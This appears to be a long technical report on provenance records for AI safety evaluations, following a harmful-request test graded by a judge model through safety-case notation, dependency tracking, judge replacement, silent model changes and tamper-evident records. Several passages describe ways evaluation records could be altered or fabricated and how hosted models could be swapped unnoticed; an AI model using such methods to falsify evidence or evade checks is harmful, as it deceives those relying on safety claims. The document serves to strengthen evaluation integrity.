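With 4.15% as the numerator, the true rate stays below 5% only if s is at least 83%. Ignoring J's false alarms is cautious because accounting for them would lower the estimated true rate.

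To estimate s, the evaluators need answers that people have independently labelled as harmful. R1 can't provide enough of them, since J found only 12. Suppose the evaluators collect 100 such answers elsewhere and J catches 95. The 95% Wilson interval for s then starts at 89%, which is high enough because 4.15% divided by 89% is 4.7%. If J caught only 90, the interval would start just below 83%, and the study would not quite support G5. The 100 answers also need to resemble M's, because J might detect harm more easily in another model's answers.

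The validation study is also an evaluation run, with J as the tested model, so it needs its own run record. Since J's name is undated, the argument needs either evidence or an assumption that J didn't change between the study and R1.

The evaluators should also include K's regrading in the argument, even though K could be wrong. If K was right about all 16 answers it marked as compliant, J caught at most 12 of them, or 75%, which is too few for G5. GSN has a dashed arrow for evidence that challenges part of an argument, and a cross for a part that a challenge has defeated.

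To support G6, somebody has to compare the 500 requests with what is known about real misuse. The coverage study should give the digest of the requests it examined, so readers can check it against f2a96c18 in R1's record. If the study finds that all the requests are in English, G6 holds only for English. The company then has to narrow G2 in the same way and reconsider G1, unless it plans to release M only to English speakers.

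Other parts of R1's record also connect to different places in the argument:

| Information | Place in the argument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, sampling settings, environment image | Run record behind Sn1 | They describe how R1 produced its result |
| Version of M | Run record and C1 | The claim and the evidence must be about the same model |
| Accuracy of J | G5 and Sn2 | It needs a separate study, which other runs can cite too |
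| Coverage of the requests | G6 and Sn3 | A digest identifies the requests but doesn't show that they are relevant |
| Differences between the test and the product | A1, or a goal with evidence | R1 sent no system prompt, but the product may have one |

A sceptic might also doubt the record itself, for example because the evaluators could have edited it. In GSN, authors can mark a solution with a small black square that points to a separate argument for trusting the evidence. The same mark on the arrow between Sn1 and G4 would point to an argument that the evidence is enough to support the claim.

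### OMG's Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

GSN was designed for diagrams, and software needs a data model. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel, v2.2* (SACM), from a consortium that writes software standards, has one part for the argument and another for the evidence. Evaluators could represent R1 like this:

| SACM element | Content for R1 |
|---|---|
| Claim | G4 |
| ArtifactReference | Sn1 |
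| AssertedEvidence | The link from Sn1 to G4 |
| Artifact | The run record |
| Property | The record's digest, the rate and the interval |
| Resource | The location of the file |
| Activity | Generation and scoring, with start and end times |
| Participant | The evaluators |
| Event | The creation of the record, or a later correction |

OMG's model, SACM, records an artifact's history as "provenance information", which overlaps heavily with PROV. In both models, activities can use or produce artifacts. SACM can also link an artifact to a claim, which PROV can't do, and can mark that link as counter-evidence, which would suit K's result.

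The main weakness for R1 is that an Artifact has only two attributes of its own, an optional version and an optional date, and no standard attribute for a digest. Evaluators can add a digest as a Property, but another team's software may not recognise it.

SACM is a specification, so it doesn't report a trial on a particular system. OMG illustrates the evidence part with a hazard log and a design specification. To use SACM with Inspect, evaluators would have to write a converter and decide for themselves how to represent a judge model.

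A team could also keep the argument and the provenance graph in one database without SACM. W3C's *PROV-O* (2013) defines PROV's terms for use in linked web data, and OntoGSN, from the German research institute fortiss, does the same for GSN's elements. If the team added one link from Sn1 to R1's score, a query could follow the links from G1 to J.

### The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit

The Rapid Assurance Curation Kit (RACK) is working software for a similar problem. GE Aerospace and the software company Galois developed it, according to *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*, a page from Vanderbilt University, which distributes RACK. RACK was part of ARCOS, a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA to speed up software certification.

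RACK collects evidence from tools that store requirements, source code, system models and build results, and combines it into one graph. Its data model has types for systems, requirements, hazards, tests and test results, and borrows the concept of an activity from PROV. For example, an assessment of confidence has three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and a link to the activity that created it. Engineers can query the graph for requirements that have no passed test. For R1, the equivalent query would find the claims that rest on a run that used J.

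The ARCOS teams used RACK with roughly 170 data files of evidence about a military system. Lockheed Martin's tool produced fragments of safety arguments with links to evidence in RACK, so the teams connected arguments to test evidence on a realistic scale. But the evidence, such as requirements and test results, was about conventional software and did not include logs from AI evaluations.

Evaluators could extend the data model with types for judge models and sampling settings, as other ARCOS teams did for their own tools. They would need to be careful with names, because RACK can suggest that two entries describe the same thing and merge them if a user agrees. This helps when one tool writes a hyphen and another doesn't, but merging j-mini-2026-09-14 with j-mini-2026-09-21 would be a mistake because J may have changed between the two dates.

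### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and judging safety arguments, pays more attention to evidence than GSN does. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), evidence must both support a claim and distinguish it from the alternatives, including its opposite.

R1 shows why. The ratio

P(E | claim) / P(E | alternative)

compares how likely the evidence E is under each. Here E is "J marks at most 12 of 500 answers as compliant". The claim is that M complies with 2.4% of requests, and the alternative is that it complies with 5%. The result depends on J (this assumes no false alarms):

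| Judge | Chance of E if M's rate is 2.4% | Chance of E if M's rate is 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| J catches every harmful answer | 58% | 0.3% | About 220 |
| J catches half of them | 99% | 52% | About 2 |

R1 is strong evidence against a rate of 5% if the judge is perfect, but weak evidence if the judge misses half the harmful answers, even though E is more likely under the claim with that judge than with a perfect one. The run record could be identical in both cases.

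Assurance 2.0 handles this dependence with side claims, which justify a step in the argument. G5 would be a side claim for the step from J's verdicts to M's true rate. The method also requires authors to record defeaters, which are specific doubts about a claim, an inference or the evidence, and to record their response to each one.

Researchers have applied these ideas to self-driving vehicles. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, calls for examining the relevance and provenance of evidence more closely. For R1, G6 covers relevance and the record behind Sn1 covers provenance. The notes describe work to support the method in Adelard's ASCE, which can track changes in linked evidence. Neither Adelard's description of ASCE nor the notes' outline of the method mentions a connection to AI evaluation logs.

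### Dynamic safety cases

Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as a management system that revises a safety case semi-automatically over time. The system links claims to the current state of the AI system and to live metrics called Safety Performance Indicators. The upper end of R1's interval could be one, with an alarm at 5%.

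The demonstration used a template for a cyber-related safety argument. Lee and colleagues don't mention a connection to harness logs. Such a connection would need more than a link to the latest number, because R1's record will always contain 4.1%. The indicator changes only if somebody reruns the test, so the system also has to detect when a rerun is due.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and developed reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They also outline three tools. One would build a safety case and update it with new test results, another would check the case and whether its evidence is authentic, and the third would store approved versions. They applied their templates to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. They say a safety case for AI can't stay fixed after approval, partly because outside providers update their models.

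### Can good records make a weak argument look strong?

One objection is that provenance records improve the part of the argument that needs the least help. A reviewer who sees matching digests, a clean commit and a working link from every claim to its evidence may become more confident in G1, although none of these shows that M is safe. The company may also prefer to spend its time on records because they are easier to get right than G3.

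This risk applies to R1, which sent each request only once and so doesn't measure how M responds to persistent users. If each attempt had an independent 2.4% chance of success, a user who sent the same harmful request 20 times would have a 38% chance of getting a harmful answer. The step from G2 to G1 would therefore be weak even if Sn1 were flawless.

The best reply is that a clear link makes this weakness easier to find. Since Sn1 supports only G4, a critic can accept the whole record and challenge the step that fails. SCSC recommends this, and warns that people too easily challenge valid evidence when they should challenge the inference from it. It also states that using GSN doesn't establish that an argument is true. If the company cited a PDF instead, the critic would first have to find out what R1 measured, and G3 would be no stronger.

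That reply works only if somebody examines the upper part of the argument. Reviewers have limited time, so a program should check the digests and versions and report the results separately from any judgement about safety. The company should also avoid combining everything into one confidence score, in which perfect records could make up for a missing argument under G3. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking Assurance 2.0 arguments by computer.

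## How does a record reveal that a dependency changed?

R1's record reveals a change only when somebody compares it with the current state of the things it lists. For a safety argument, the check has five steps:

1. Collect the dependencies of each evidence node. A program opens the record that the node points to and lists everything the score depends on, including the inputs of any earlier runs.
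2. Look up the current identifier of each dependency and compare it with the recorded one.
3. Mark the evidence as "needs review" if an identifier differs.
4. Follow the argument upwards from the marked evidence to the claims that rest on it.
5. Accept the evidence with a written reason, score the stored answers again, repeat the run, or withdraw the evidence.

A program can do the first four steps, but the fifth needs someone who understands the test.

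Suppose the company runs the check on 5 October. Three days earlier, Provider B redirected the name j-mini to a new model, J2, and its responses now contain the name j-mini-2. A developer has also corrected a spelling mistake in the harness's README file, which explains how to install it. For Sn1, the node that points to R1's result, the comparison might look like this:

| Dependency | Recorded | Current | Same? |
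|---|---|---|---|
| M, served identifier | m-large-2026-08-20 | m-large-2026-08-20 | Yes |
| J, served identifier | j-mini | j-mini-2 | No |
| Dataset | f2a96c18 | f2a96c18 | Yes |
| Grading template | c07d3f6a | c07d3f6a | Yes |
| Harness and analysis code | 41c7e0da | a90b2e6f | No |
| Environment image | d81f4b37 | d81f4b37 | Yes |

To get the current values, the program hashes the files, looks up the repository's latest commit, and sends each hosted model one short request to check the name it returns.

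For the judge and the code, "current" means the version the evaluators would use if they repeated R1 today. For M, it means the version customers use. The evaluators requested m-large, but the product might request a fixed snapshot, so their test request might not reach the same model. The program should therefore take M's name from the product's settings.

Two rows differ, so Sn1 needs review. Marking it invalid would be wrong, because one difference is a spelling correction and the 500 stored verdicts still accurately record what J returned.

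### DVC's check of files

DVC, the tool that tracks the files of each step in a project, automates the second step for files. According to the command's reference page, *status*, `dvc status` compares the files on disk with the digests in the lock file and lists those that differ. For a dataset imported from another repository, the command also checks the original and prints "update available" if it has changed. Renku, a similar tool, lists outdated outputs together with the inputs that changed.

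Checking a single step can miss a change in an earlier one. In one of DVC's examples, someone edits the code of an early step and then checks the final model, and the command reports that everything is up to date. DVC searches earlier steps and finds the edit only when the `--with-deps` option is used. Similarly, if R1's evaluators reworded a request and checked only the scoring step, the check would show no change, because M's old answers would still be on disk.

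DVC can't hash a hosted judge, but the evaluators can work around this. They declare generation and scoring as separate steps, and a script asks Provider B for J's served identifier every night and writes it to a file, judge.txt, which they declare as an input to scoring. After J's replacement, `dvc status` would print something like this:

```
score:
	changed deps:
		modified:           judge.txt
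```

The generation step isn't in the list, so M's answers don't need to be regenerated. The command can also return a code to another program for "up to date" or "not up to date", so the evaluators could run it every night. But DVC doesn't track which safety claims depend on the score.

### Kelly and McDermid's method

*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (Kelly and McDermid, 1999) describes a method for tracing those claims in arguments written in Goal Structuring Notation. Kelly and McDermid developed it after safety engineers at Rolls-Royce described how hard it was to find the indirect effects of a change in long written safety cases.

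The method has a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, an engineer recognises a problem, identifies which element of the argument it challenges, and follows the links from there. A challenge to a piece of evidence spreads to the claims above it. A challenge to context spreads further, because context also applies to everything below the claim it is attached to. In R1's argument, the new judge challenges Sn1, then G4 (the interval ends below 5%), then G2 (M complies with fewer than 5% of harmful requests), then G1 (the company can release M). If Provider A had replaced M instead, the challenge would start at C1, which defines "M", and reach every claim and piece of evidence under G2.

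These rules find only potential damage. Kelly and McDermid call their approach pessimistic and leave the engineer to decide which marked elements the change really affects.

In the recovery phase, the engineer can weaken the claim, restrict its context or find more evidence. The engineer starts the repair at the highest damaged claim and works down to the evidence. Because a repair can cause new damage, the engineer has to put it through the same check.

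Their worked example is close to R1's situation. A nuclear reactor's control system has to respond within 5 seconds. Two pieces of evidence support the claim that it does: an analysis of the code, which gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and tests, in which the slowest response took 2.4 seconds. The engineers then learn that the analysis tool has a flaw. This also challenges the 5-second claim, but the tests still support it with a wide margin. The engineers could accept the damage or postpone the repair, though the best option is probably to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, they would have to update the analysis result, but the 5-second claim would stand.

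Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs an impact before it reaches the passengers. R1's margin is very small, since four more "complied" verdicts would use it up. G4 has no second line of evidence.

| | DVC's status check | Kelly and McDermid's method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A file whose digest differs | A problem that an engineer has recognised |
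| Links followed | From files to the steps that use them | From evidence and context to claims |
| Result | Steps that may need repeating | Claims that may have lost support |
| Relevance of the change | DVC counts every change unless the user overrides it | An engineer judges each marked element |
| Blind spot | Undeclared files and hosted models | Links between two pieces of evidence |

The last blind spot matters for R1 because Sn2, the study that measured J's accuracy, depends on J just as Sn1 does, but the argument has no arrow between Sn1 and Sn2. An engineer who started from Sn1 alone could repair the score and forget that the accuracy study describes a judge no longer in use. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to resolve such links before turning to the argument. A provenance graph makes this easy because a query that starts from J finds both Sn1 and Sn2.

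### R1 gets a new judge

R1 needs attention even though M is the same model as before and J's verdicts are on file. If M had changed, R1 would describe a model that customers no longer use. Retiring J doesn't make its earlier verdicts wrong, but nobody can test its accuracy any further, and future runs will use J2, so their scores won't be comparable with R1's. Provider B may also have replaced J because of a fault.

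The cheapest adequate response depends on what changed:

| What changed | What is still usable | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis code | Answers and verdicts | Recalculate the result |
| Judge, grading prompt or parser | Answers | Score again |
| Wording of 10 requests | The other 490 answers | Send the 10 new requests, and score those answers |
| M | Nothing, for claims about the new version | Repeat the whole run |

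The evaluators therefore give M's 500 stored answers to J2, which takes 500 calls to J2 and none to M. J2 marks 21 as compliant, or 4.2%, with a 95% interval from about 2.8% to 6.3%. The interval includes 5%, so the evaluators can no longer conclude that the rate is below 5%, nor can they conclude that it is above.

The two judges may disagree even though their intervals overlap. Both graded the same answers, so the evaluators can compare the verdicts one by one. Suppose the 21 answers that J2 marked "complied" include all 12 that J did. Then the other nine changed from "refused" to "complied". If changes in either direction were equally likely, all nine would go the same way only 0.4% of the time, so J2 is almost certainly stricter than J.

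J2 is stricter than J, but its extra flags may be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the 488 answers that J had passed, that would be about ten false alarms, enough to explain the whole difference. Before relying on J2, the evaluators need a new accuracy study that includes known refusals as well as known harmful answers.

In the meantime, G4 has lost its support. The evaluators have several ways to restore it or replace it:

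- People could read the nine disputed answers. If they find at most three of them harmful, the total is at most 15 and the upper end of the interval is 4.9%. The evaluators should set this rule before anyone starts reading. They should also have people check some answers that both judges passed.
- They could test more requests. If the rate under J2 stayed at 4.2%, it would take about 2,850 requests for the interval to end below 5%.
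- They could weaken G2 to "fewer than 7%", but then they would have to check whether G3 still holds, because it argues that serious harm is unlikely at a rate below 5%.
- They could withdraw R1 and leave G2 unsupported until they have better evidence.

Both scores belong in the provenance graph, with J2's attached to the argument as evidence against G4 until the evaluators know which judge was wrong. Keeping only J's 2.4% because it supports the claim isn't legitimate.

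### False alarms

The other difference in the comparison came from the README file. R1's record identifies the code by one commit for the whole repository, so correcting a single letter in any file flags every run that used the earlier commit. Updates to the harness would have the same effect. Inspect had 26 releases in two months, and a company that reviewed all its evidence after each one would soon stop paying attention.

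Methods for detecting changes often flag too much. *Code dependency improvements*, a post on DVC's forum, calls needless reruns one of the biggest inconveniences in over a year of using the tool, because DVC treats a changed code comment as a changed dependency. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of methods for keeping safety cases up to date, found that existing methods mark more elements than a change affects. It also found that companies still do this work by hand, which is expensive and error-prone.

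One remedy is to divide the code into finer nodes. Instead of one commit, the record can list a digest for each file that affects the result, or even each prompt and setting separately. DVC already does this for parameters: its lock file can list individual values from a settings file, so a step doesn't need repeating just because someone changed an unrelated value in the same file. This table shows which changes would trigger an alarm for R1 at each level:

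| Change | One commit | A digest per file | A digest per prompt and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spelling correction in the README | Alarm | None | None |
| A new comment in the parser | Alarm | Alarm | None |
| A new temperature for another test in a shared settings file | Alarm | Alarm | None |
| A reworded grading prompt | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| A parser that takes the first match instead of the last | Alarm | Alarm | None |

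In the last row, the change to the parser could alter R1's result, but the finest record doesn't show it because nobody made a node for the parser's code. It's safer to record the commit as well. When the commit differs, a program can list the files that changed and automatically dismiss the alarm if none of them can affect the run. Documentation edits can affect it, because some agent frameworks copy a tool's description from the documentation text in its code, so editing that text changes what the model reads.

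The evaluators can often test whether a flagged change matters. For example, they can run a new version of the parser on J's 500 stored replies. If the digest of the verdicts is still b40d718c, the new version makes no difference to R1. This test takes a few seconds and requires no model calls. After an update to the harness, they can rebuild all 500 prompts and compare them with the stored ones.

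When the evaluators accept a change, they should write down why. Kelly and McDermid recommend adding a justification to the argument wherever an engineer has decided that a change has no impact, because a wrong decision of this kind can hide the change's real consequences. For the README file, the note could be as short as this:

```json
{
  "evidence": "Sn1",
  "dependency": "harness_and_analysis_commit",
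  "recorded": "41c7e0da",
  "current": "a90b2e6f",
  "decision": "accept",
  "reason": "Only README.md differs",
  "date": "2026-10-05"
}
```

The program can then ignore this pair of commits but raise a new alarm at the next one.

The note should be separate from R1's record. DVC's *commit* describes a command that accepts an edited file without repeating the step. In its example, DVC updates the lock file after the user confirms, and the file then lists the new code's digest next to an output from the old code. According to the documentation, DVC can't guarantee reproducibility in such cases. If the evaluators overwrote R1's record in the same way, it would no longer describe the run accurately.

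### Dependencies that nobody recorded

False alarms waste time, but missed changes are more dangerous because nobody knows to look for them. A comparison covers only what is in the record. R1's record has no entry for the safety classifier that Provider A may run in front of M, so an update to the classifier would not show up in the comparison.

Adding a forgotten dependency later helps only partly. DVC lets users declare a missing file after a step has run, without repeating the step, but it then stores the digest of the file's current contents. If someone edited the file after the step ran, the lock file will contain the digest of the wrong version, and no later check will reveal the error.

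Facchini's study of investment decisions by language models shows how hard it can be to reconstruct a missing entry. In the first round of tests, in September 2025, the software didn't store the served identifiers. A year later, the only evidence left was the providers' bills and the code that had sent the requests. For three of the four models, the input token counts on the bills matched the study's own records to within a few per cent. For the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the usage history no longer went back far enough, so only the code indicates which model answered. GPT-4.1 was also the only one of the four still available under the same identifier, and the study's main comparison over time depends on it.

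### Changed behaviour under an unchanged name

An assumption can become false even though every identifier stays the same. Kelly and McDermid give the example of a buzzer that warns British train drivers about a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers will react to the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and then the argument fails even though the equipment has not changed.

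Facchini tested hosted models for similar changes on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026 and five weeks later, making 248,400 calls in total. In each run, a model assessed the same startup pitch 5,400 times, with different founders. One measure of bias was the extra money for founders from elite universities, expressed as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation).

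GPT-4.1's measured bias (d) fell by about a fifth in a year, from 0.47 to 0.37. Five weeks later it was 0.38, which suggests that the fall was more than ordinary variation between runs. Facchini measured nine such effects, and they had changed overall (joint test, p = 0.005).

The evidence for any single effect is weaker. The 5,400 calls used only 36 founder names, and answers about the same name are not independent. In a test that corrects for this and for making nine comparisons, none of the nine changes was significant, including the change in the elite-university effect. Facchini also formed the hypothesis after collecting the data from the first two rounds. The study is good evidence that GPT-4.1's pattern of answers changed, but "four fifths" is only a rough estimate.

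The cause is unknown. Facchini could rule out the prompts because the software had saved every finished prompt, and the files from the two years were identical byte for byte. At least two explanations remain: OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or put a different model behind the name. OpenAI says in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output, but no document records such a change between the two tests.

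The results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 show that a served identifier from 2025 might not have settled the question. The software stored the served identifier for every call to this model, and it always matched the requested name. The evaluators' code and settings were also the same in both runs. Yet d rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and the increase remained significant after correction. With only one repeat, Facchini can't tell whether the model changed permanently or its results normally vary this much. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite-university effect halved over the same five weeks, but it had also moved a lot between the first and second half of a single run, so Facchini attributes the difference to instability.

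Matching digests can prove that the evaluators' own files haven't changed. A new served identifier proves that the provider has changed the model's label, but an unchanged identifier doesn't prove that the model is the same, because the provider decides when to change the label. When behaviour changes under the same label, evaluators can use a complete record to rule out causes on their own side, but not to identify the cause on the provider's side.

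### Watching for silent changes

Evaluators can catch such a change in a judge by regularly having it regrade saved borderline answers, but they have to allow for random variation when they set the alarm level. Suppose an unchanged judge gives a different verdict on an average of 5% of 40 such answers each time, and the evaluators raise an alarm at six or more different verdicts. If the verdicts vary independently, an unchanged judge causes a false alarm in 1.4% of checks, which is less than once a year on average with weekly checks. A new judge that changes 20% of the verdicts triggers the alarm in 84% of checks, but one that changes 10% triggers it in only 21%.

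A repeated test should also cover more than one measure. When Facchini replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 with its successor, the gap between elite-university founders' and other founders' chances of getting any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among founders who were funded, the extra money for those from elite universities fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so someone who tracked only that amount would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

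Announcements by providers are easier to monitor, though they often come late. Facchini compared the notice periods that companies state for their regular models with what happened to the models in the study:

| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
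| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement so far |
| Together AI, the host of DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for redirects | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

The stated notice periods range from zero to six months, and none of the contracts guarantees them. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the stated period with the actual notice, the company gave half of what it had stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. It disclosed this in its changelog but, according to Facchini, not in the model's responses, so a program that compares only served identifiers would miss the change. Facchini recommends treating every retirement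 notice, redirect or changed fingerprint as a reason to test again.

Evaluators should act on a retirement notice while the old model still exists. As *DatalogBench* points out, a record can show that a name now refers to a different model, but it can't restore the old one. If Provider B had announced J's replacement in advance, R1's evaluators could have given both judges the same few hundred human-labelled answers before J disappeared. They would then know whether the nine extra verdicts were J's misses or J2's false alarms.

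## Can the record itself be trusted?

Comparing R1's record with the current state of its dependencies works only if the record is accurate, and there are three ways it might not be. An honest record can contain a mistake, such as a harness fault that logs the wrong cache setting. Someone can alter an accurate record after the run, and four changed verdicts can decide whether R1 supports its claim. Or someone can fabricate the record by writing down 500 verdicts without ever calling J. No single remedy covers all three:

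| Remedy | Honest mistake | Later alteration | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the answers again or repeating the run | Often reveals it | Often reveals it | Often reveals it |
| Signature with a public timestamp | No help | Reveals it | Shows only who is responsible |
| Protected hardware or a zero-knowledge proof | No help if the test's own code is faulty | Reveals it | Prevents it for the steps covered |

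### Edits in Inspect

Most changes to a record are legitimate corrections. Suppose one of R1's evaluators reads M's answer to request 17 and concludes that J was wrong to mark it as compliant. She can change the verdict with Inspect's `edit_score` function, which also recalculates the compliance rate. According to UK AISI, the log keeps a history of such changes:

| Change | What the log keeps |
|---|---|
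| Edited score | The original and all later values, with time, author and reason |
| Edited tags or metadata | The original values and a list of edits, with time, author and reason |
| Invalidated sample | Time, author and reason |
| Setting changed during the run | The new value, whether other tasks were affected, time, author and reason |
| Invalidated sample restored | Possibly nothing, because the function accepts no author or reason |

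Invalidation deserves the closest scrutiny because, when evaluators run a set of evaluations, Inspect automatically retries logs that contain invalidated samples. If someone invalidated only the 12 answers that J marked as compliant, M would answer those 12 requests again and would probably refuse some of them.

This history is useful to honest teams but doesn't prevent tampering. The author's name is whatever text the editor typed. The history is also in the same file as the scores, and the function that saves a log overwrites the original file by default. Someone could assign a new verdict directly in Python without calling `edit_score`, save the log, and leave no history of the change. UK AISI makes the same point in a warning about running code from other people's logs: "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it".

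### Hash chains and signatures

A hash chain makes it harder to remove an edit from the history. Each entry's digest also covers the digest of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i. With invented digests, R1's chain might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Chain digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1's record, with digest a4c81e57 | 3be8d210 |
| 2 | Verdict 17 changed to "refused", with author and reason | 70c5fa94 |
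| 3 | README change accepted | e18b2d67 |

If someone deletes entry 2, the digest of entry 3 no longer matches. But the owner of the file can recalculate the whole chain in less than a second, so the chain is useful only if somebody else has a copy of the latest digest. If the company that relies on R1 wrote the digest e18b2d67 into its safety argument on 5 October, the evaluators could no longer change the first three entries without detection.

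A digital signature also shows who vouches for the record. The evaluators create two linked keys, keep the private one secret and publish the other. Their software uses the private key to compute a signature for the record's digest, a4c81e57. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that digest, but can't produce a signature for a different one. If an outsider changes a verdict, the digest changes and the signature no longer fits. The evaluators, however, can sign an altered record and put any date on it.

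### Transparency logs

To rule out backdating, an independent party has to record the time. A transparency log is a public list to which the operator can only add entries. For R1 it would work like this:

1. The evaluators submit their signed digest at 09:45 on 14 September, a few minutes after the run ends, and the operator adds it with the time.
2. The operator's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and continues until a single root digest remains, which the operator publishes.
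3. To prove that R1's entry is in the list, the operator supplies the digests that lead from the entry to the root. For a million entries, this takes about 20 digests.
4. When the list grows, the operator proves that the new root still covers all the old entries unchanged.

An operator could show different lists to different people, so independent observers need to compare the roots they receive.

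If the evaluators alter four verdicts in October, they can submit the new version, but its entry will have an October date. The log contains only digests, so the harmful requests stay private. A timestamp proves the record existed by 09:45, but not when the run took place. The log also can't reveal runs that nobody entered.

### In-toto attestations

So far the evaluators have signed one digest for the whole record. With in-toto, an open-source framework for securing the steps by which software is made, they can sign a separate statement about each step. A statement has a subject, which identifies the files it is about, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them. This is a simplified statement for R1's scoring (the real format has a header and identifies the predicate type by a web address):

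```json
{
  "subject": [{"name": "verdicts.jsonl",
               "digest": {"sha256": "b40d718c"}}],
  "predicateType": "evaluation-scoring",
  "predicate": {
    "answers_sha256": "6ea2c95f",
    "judge_served": "j-mini",
    "template_sha256": "c07d3f6a",
    "harness_commit": "41c7e0da"
  }
}
```

The statement for the generation step has the digest 6ea2c95f as its subject, so a program can check that J graded the answers that M's run produced. If someone had replaced those answers with less harmful ones before the grading, the digest of the graded answers would not match. The program can also check that the right team signed each step.

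However, `judge_served` is only text that the signer supplied. If the evaluators had used a cheaper judge but recorded "j-mini", every signature would still be valid. A signature proves who made a statement and that the statement hasn't changed since, but it can't prove that J did the grading. The evaluators could also sign a false statement without knowing it. *NANOZK* points out that a provider could substitute a cheaper model, compress the weights or return stored answers, and its customers would have no cryptographic way to tell.

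Provider B could sign every verdict it returns. This would stop the evaluators from inventing verdicts, but readers would still have to trust Provider B about which model it ran.

### Committing to secret test items

Digests and timestamps work better for showing that nobody changed a secret test. If R1's evaluators enter the digest of their requests, f2a96c18, in a transparency log before the run, they can't later replace the requests that M failed with easier ones. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest that a developer could use the hash of a private test to show progress from one model to the next. They add that such results carry no information by themselves, because outsiders can't tell from the hash how good the test is.

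A digest does not keep content secret if the content is short or guessable. A single digest of the whole dataset is safer than one per item, but even a whole file can be guessable. R1's record includes a digest of the verdicts file. Suppose that file contains only the item numbers and the word "complied" or "refused", and that M complied with just two requests. Only 124,750 files would be possible, so anyone could hash them all in seconds and learn which two requests worked.

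The remedy is a salt, a long random value that the evaluators hash together with the content:

D = H(s, x)

The commitment is computed from the content x and a salt s of 128 random bits, so an outsider would have to guess both to match it. The evaluators keep s secret and reveal it with x when an auditor needs to check the commitment. If each item has its own salt, they can reveal one item without exposing the others.

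A commitment keeps the requests out of the published record, but Provider A still received all 500 in plain text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that test prompts may leak into training data even with contracts and promises not to keep logs.

### Running the test inside an enclave

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, can keep the requests from the provider and also make fabrication much harder. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so the machine's owner can't read what is running there. The chip also hashes the software in the enclave and signs the digest with a key that only the chip holds. This signed statement is a hardware attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it for evaluations in four steps:

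1. The enclave starts from a published software image, and the chip attests to it.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The software in the enclave hashes the weights, test code and dataset, and runs the test.
4. The chip signs these digests together with the result, and the software publishes them in a transparency log.

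Users can later check that the model answering them has the same weights digest as the one in the audit.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors at Amazon with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one and $0.12 on the graphics processor. By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which matches the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from not having a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about 5 times with one.

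An attestation would prove that these results came from a real run, but not that they are precise or apply to the uncompressed model. The compressed model produced toxic output in 2.4% of test cases in the enclave and in 2.0% and 1.7% outside it, a difference the researchers attribute to random sampling. It also scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, so an audit of a compressed copy is only a rough guide to the original.

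Trask and colleagues have since tested a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The prompts came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. The researchers put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure they took from Nvidia and did not measure themselves. They say the legal agreements and code reviews are now a bigger obstacle than the computing.

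In principle, the design lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only approved functions that can't send data out. Google's code for running Gemini didn't meet this condition, so the auditors accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, so the arrangement still required a lot of trust in Google. The researchers leave larger models, which need several machines, to future work.

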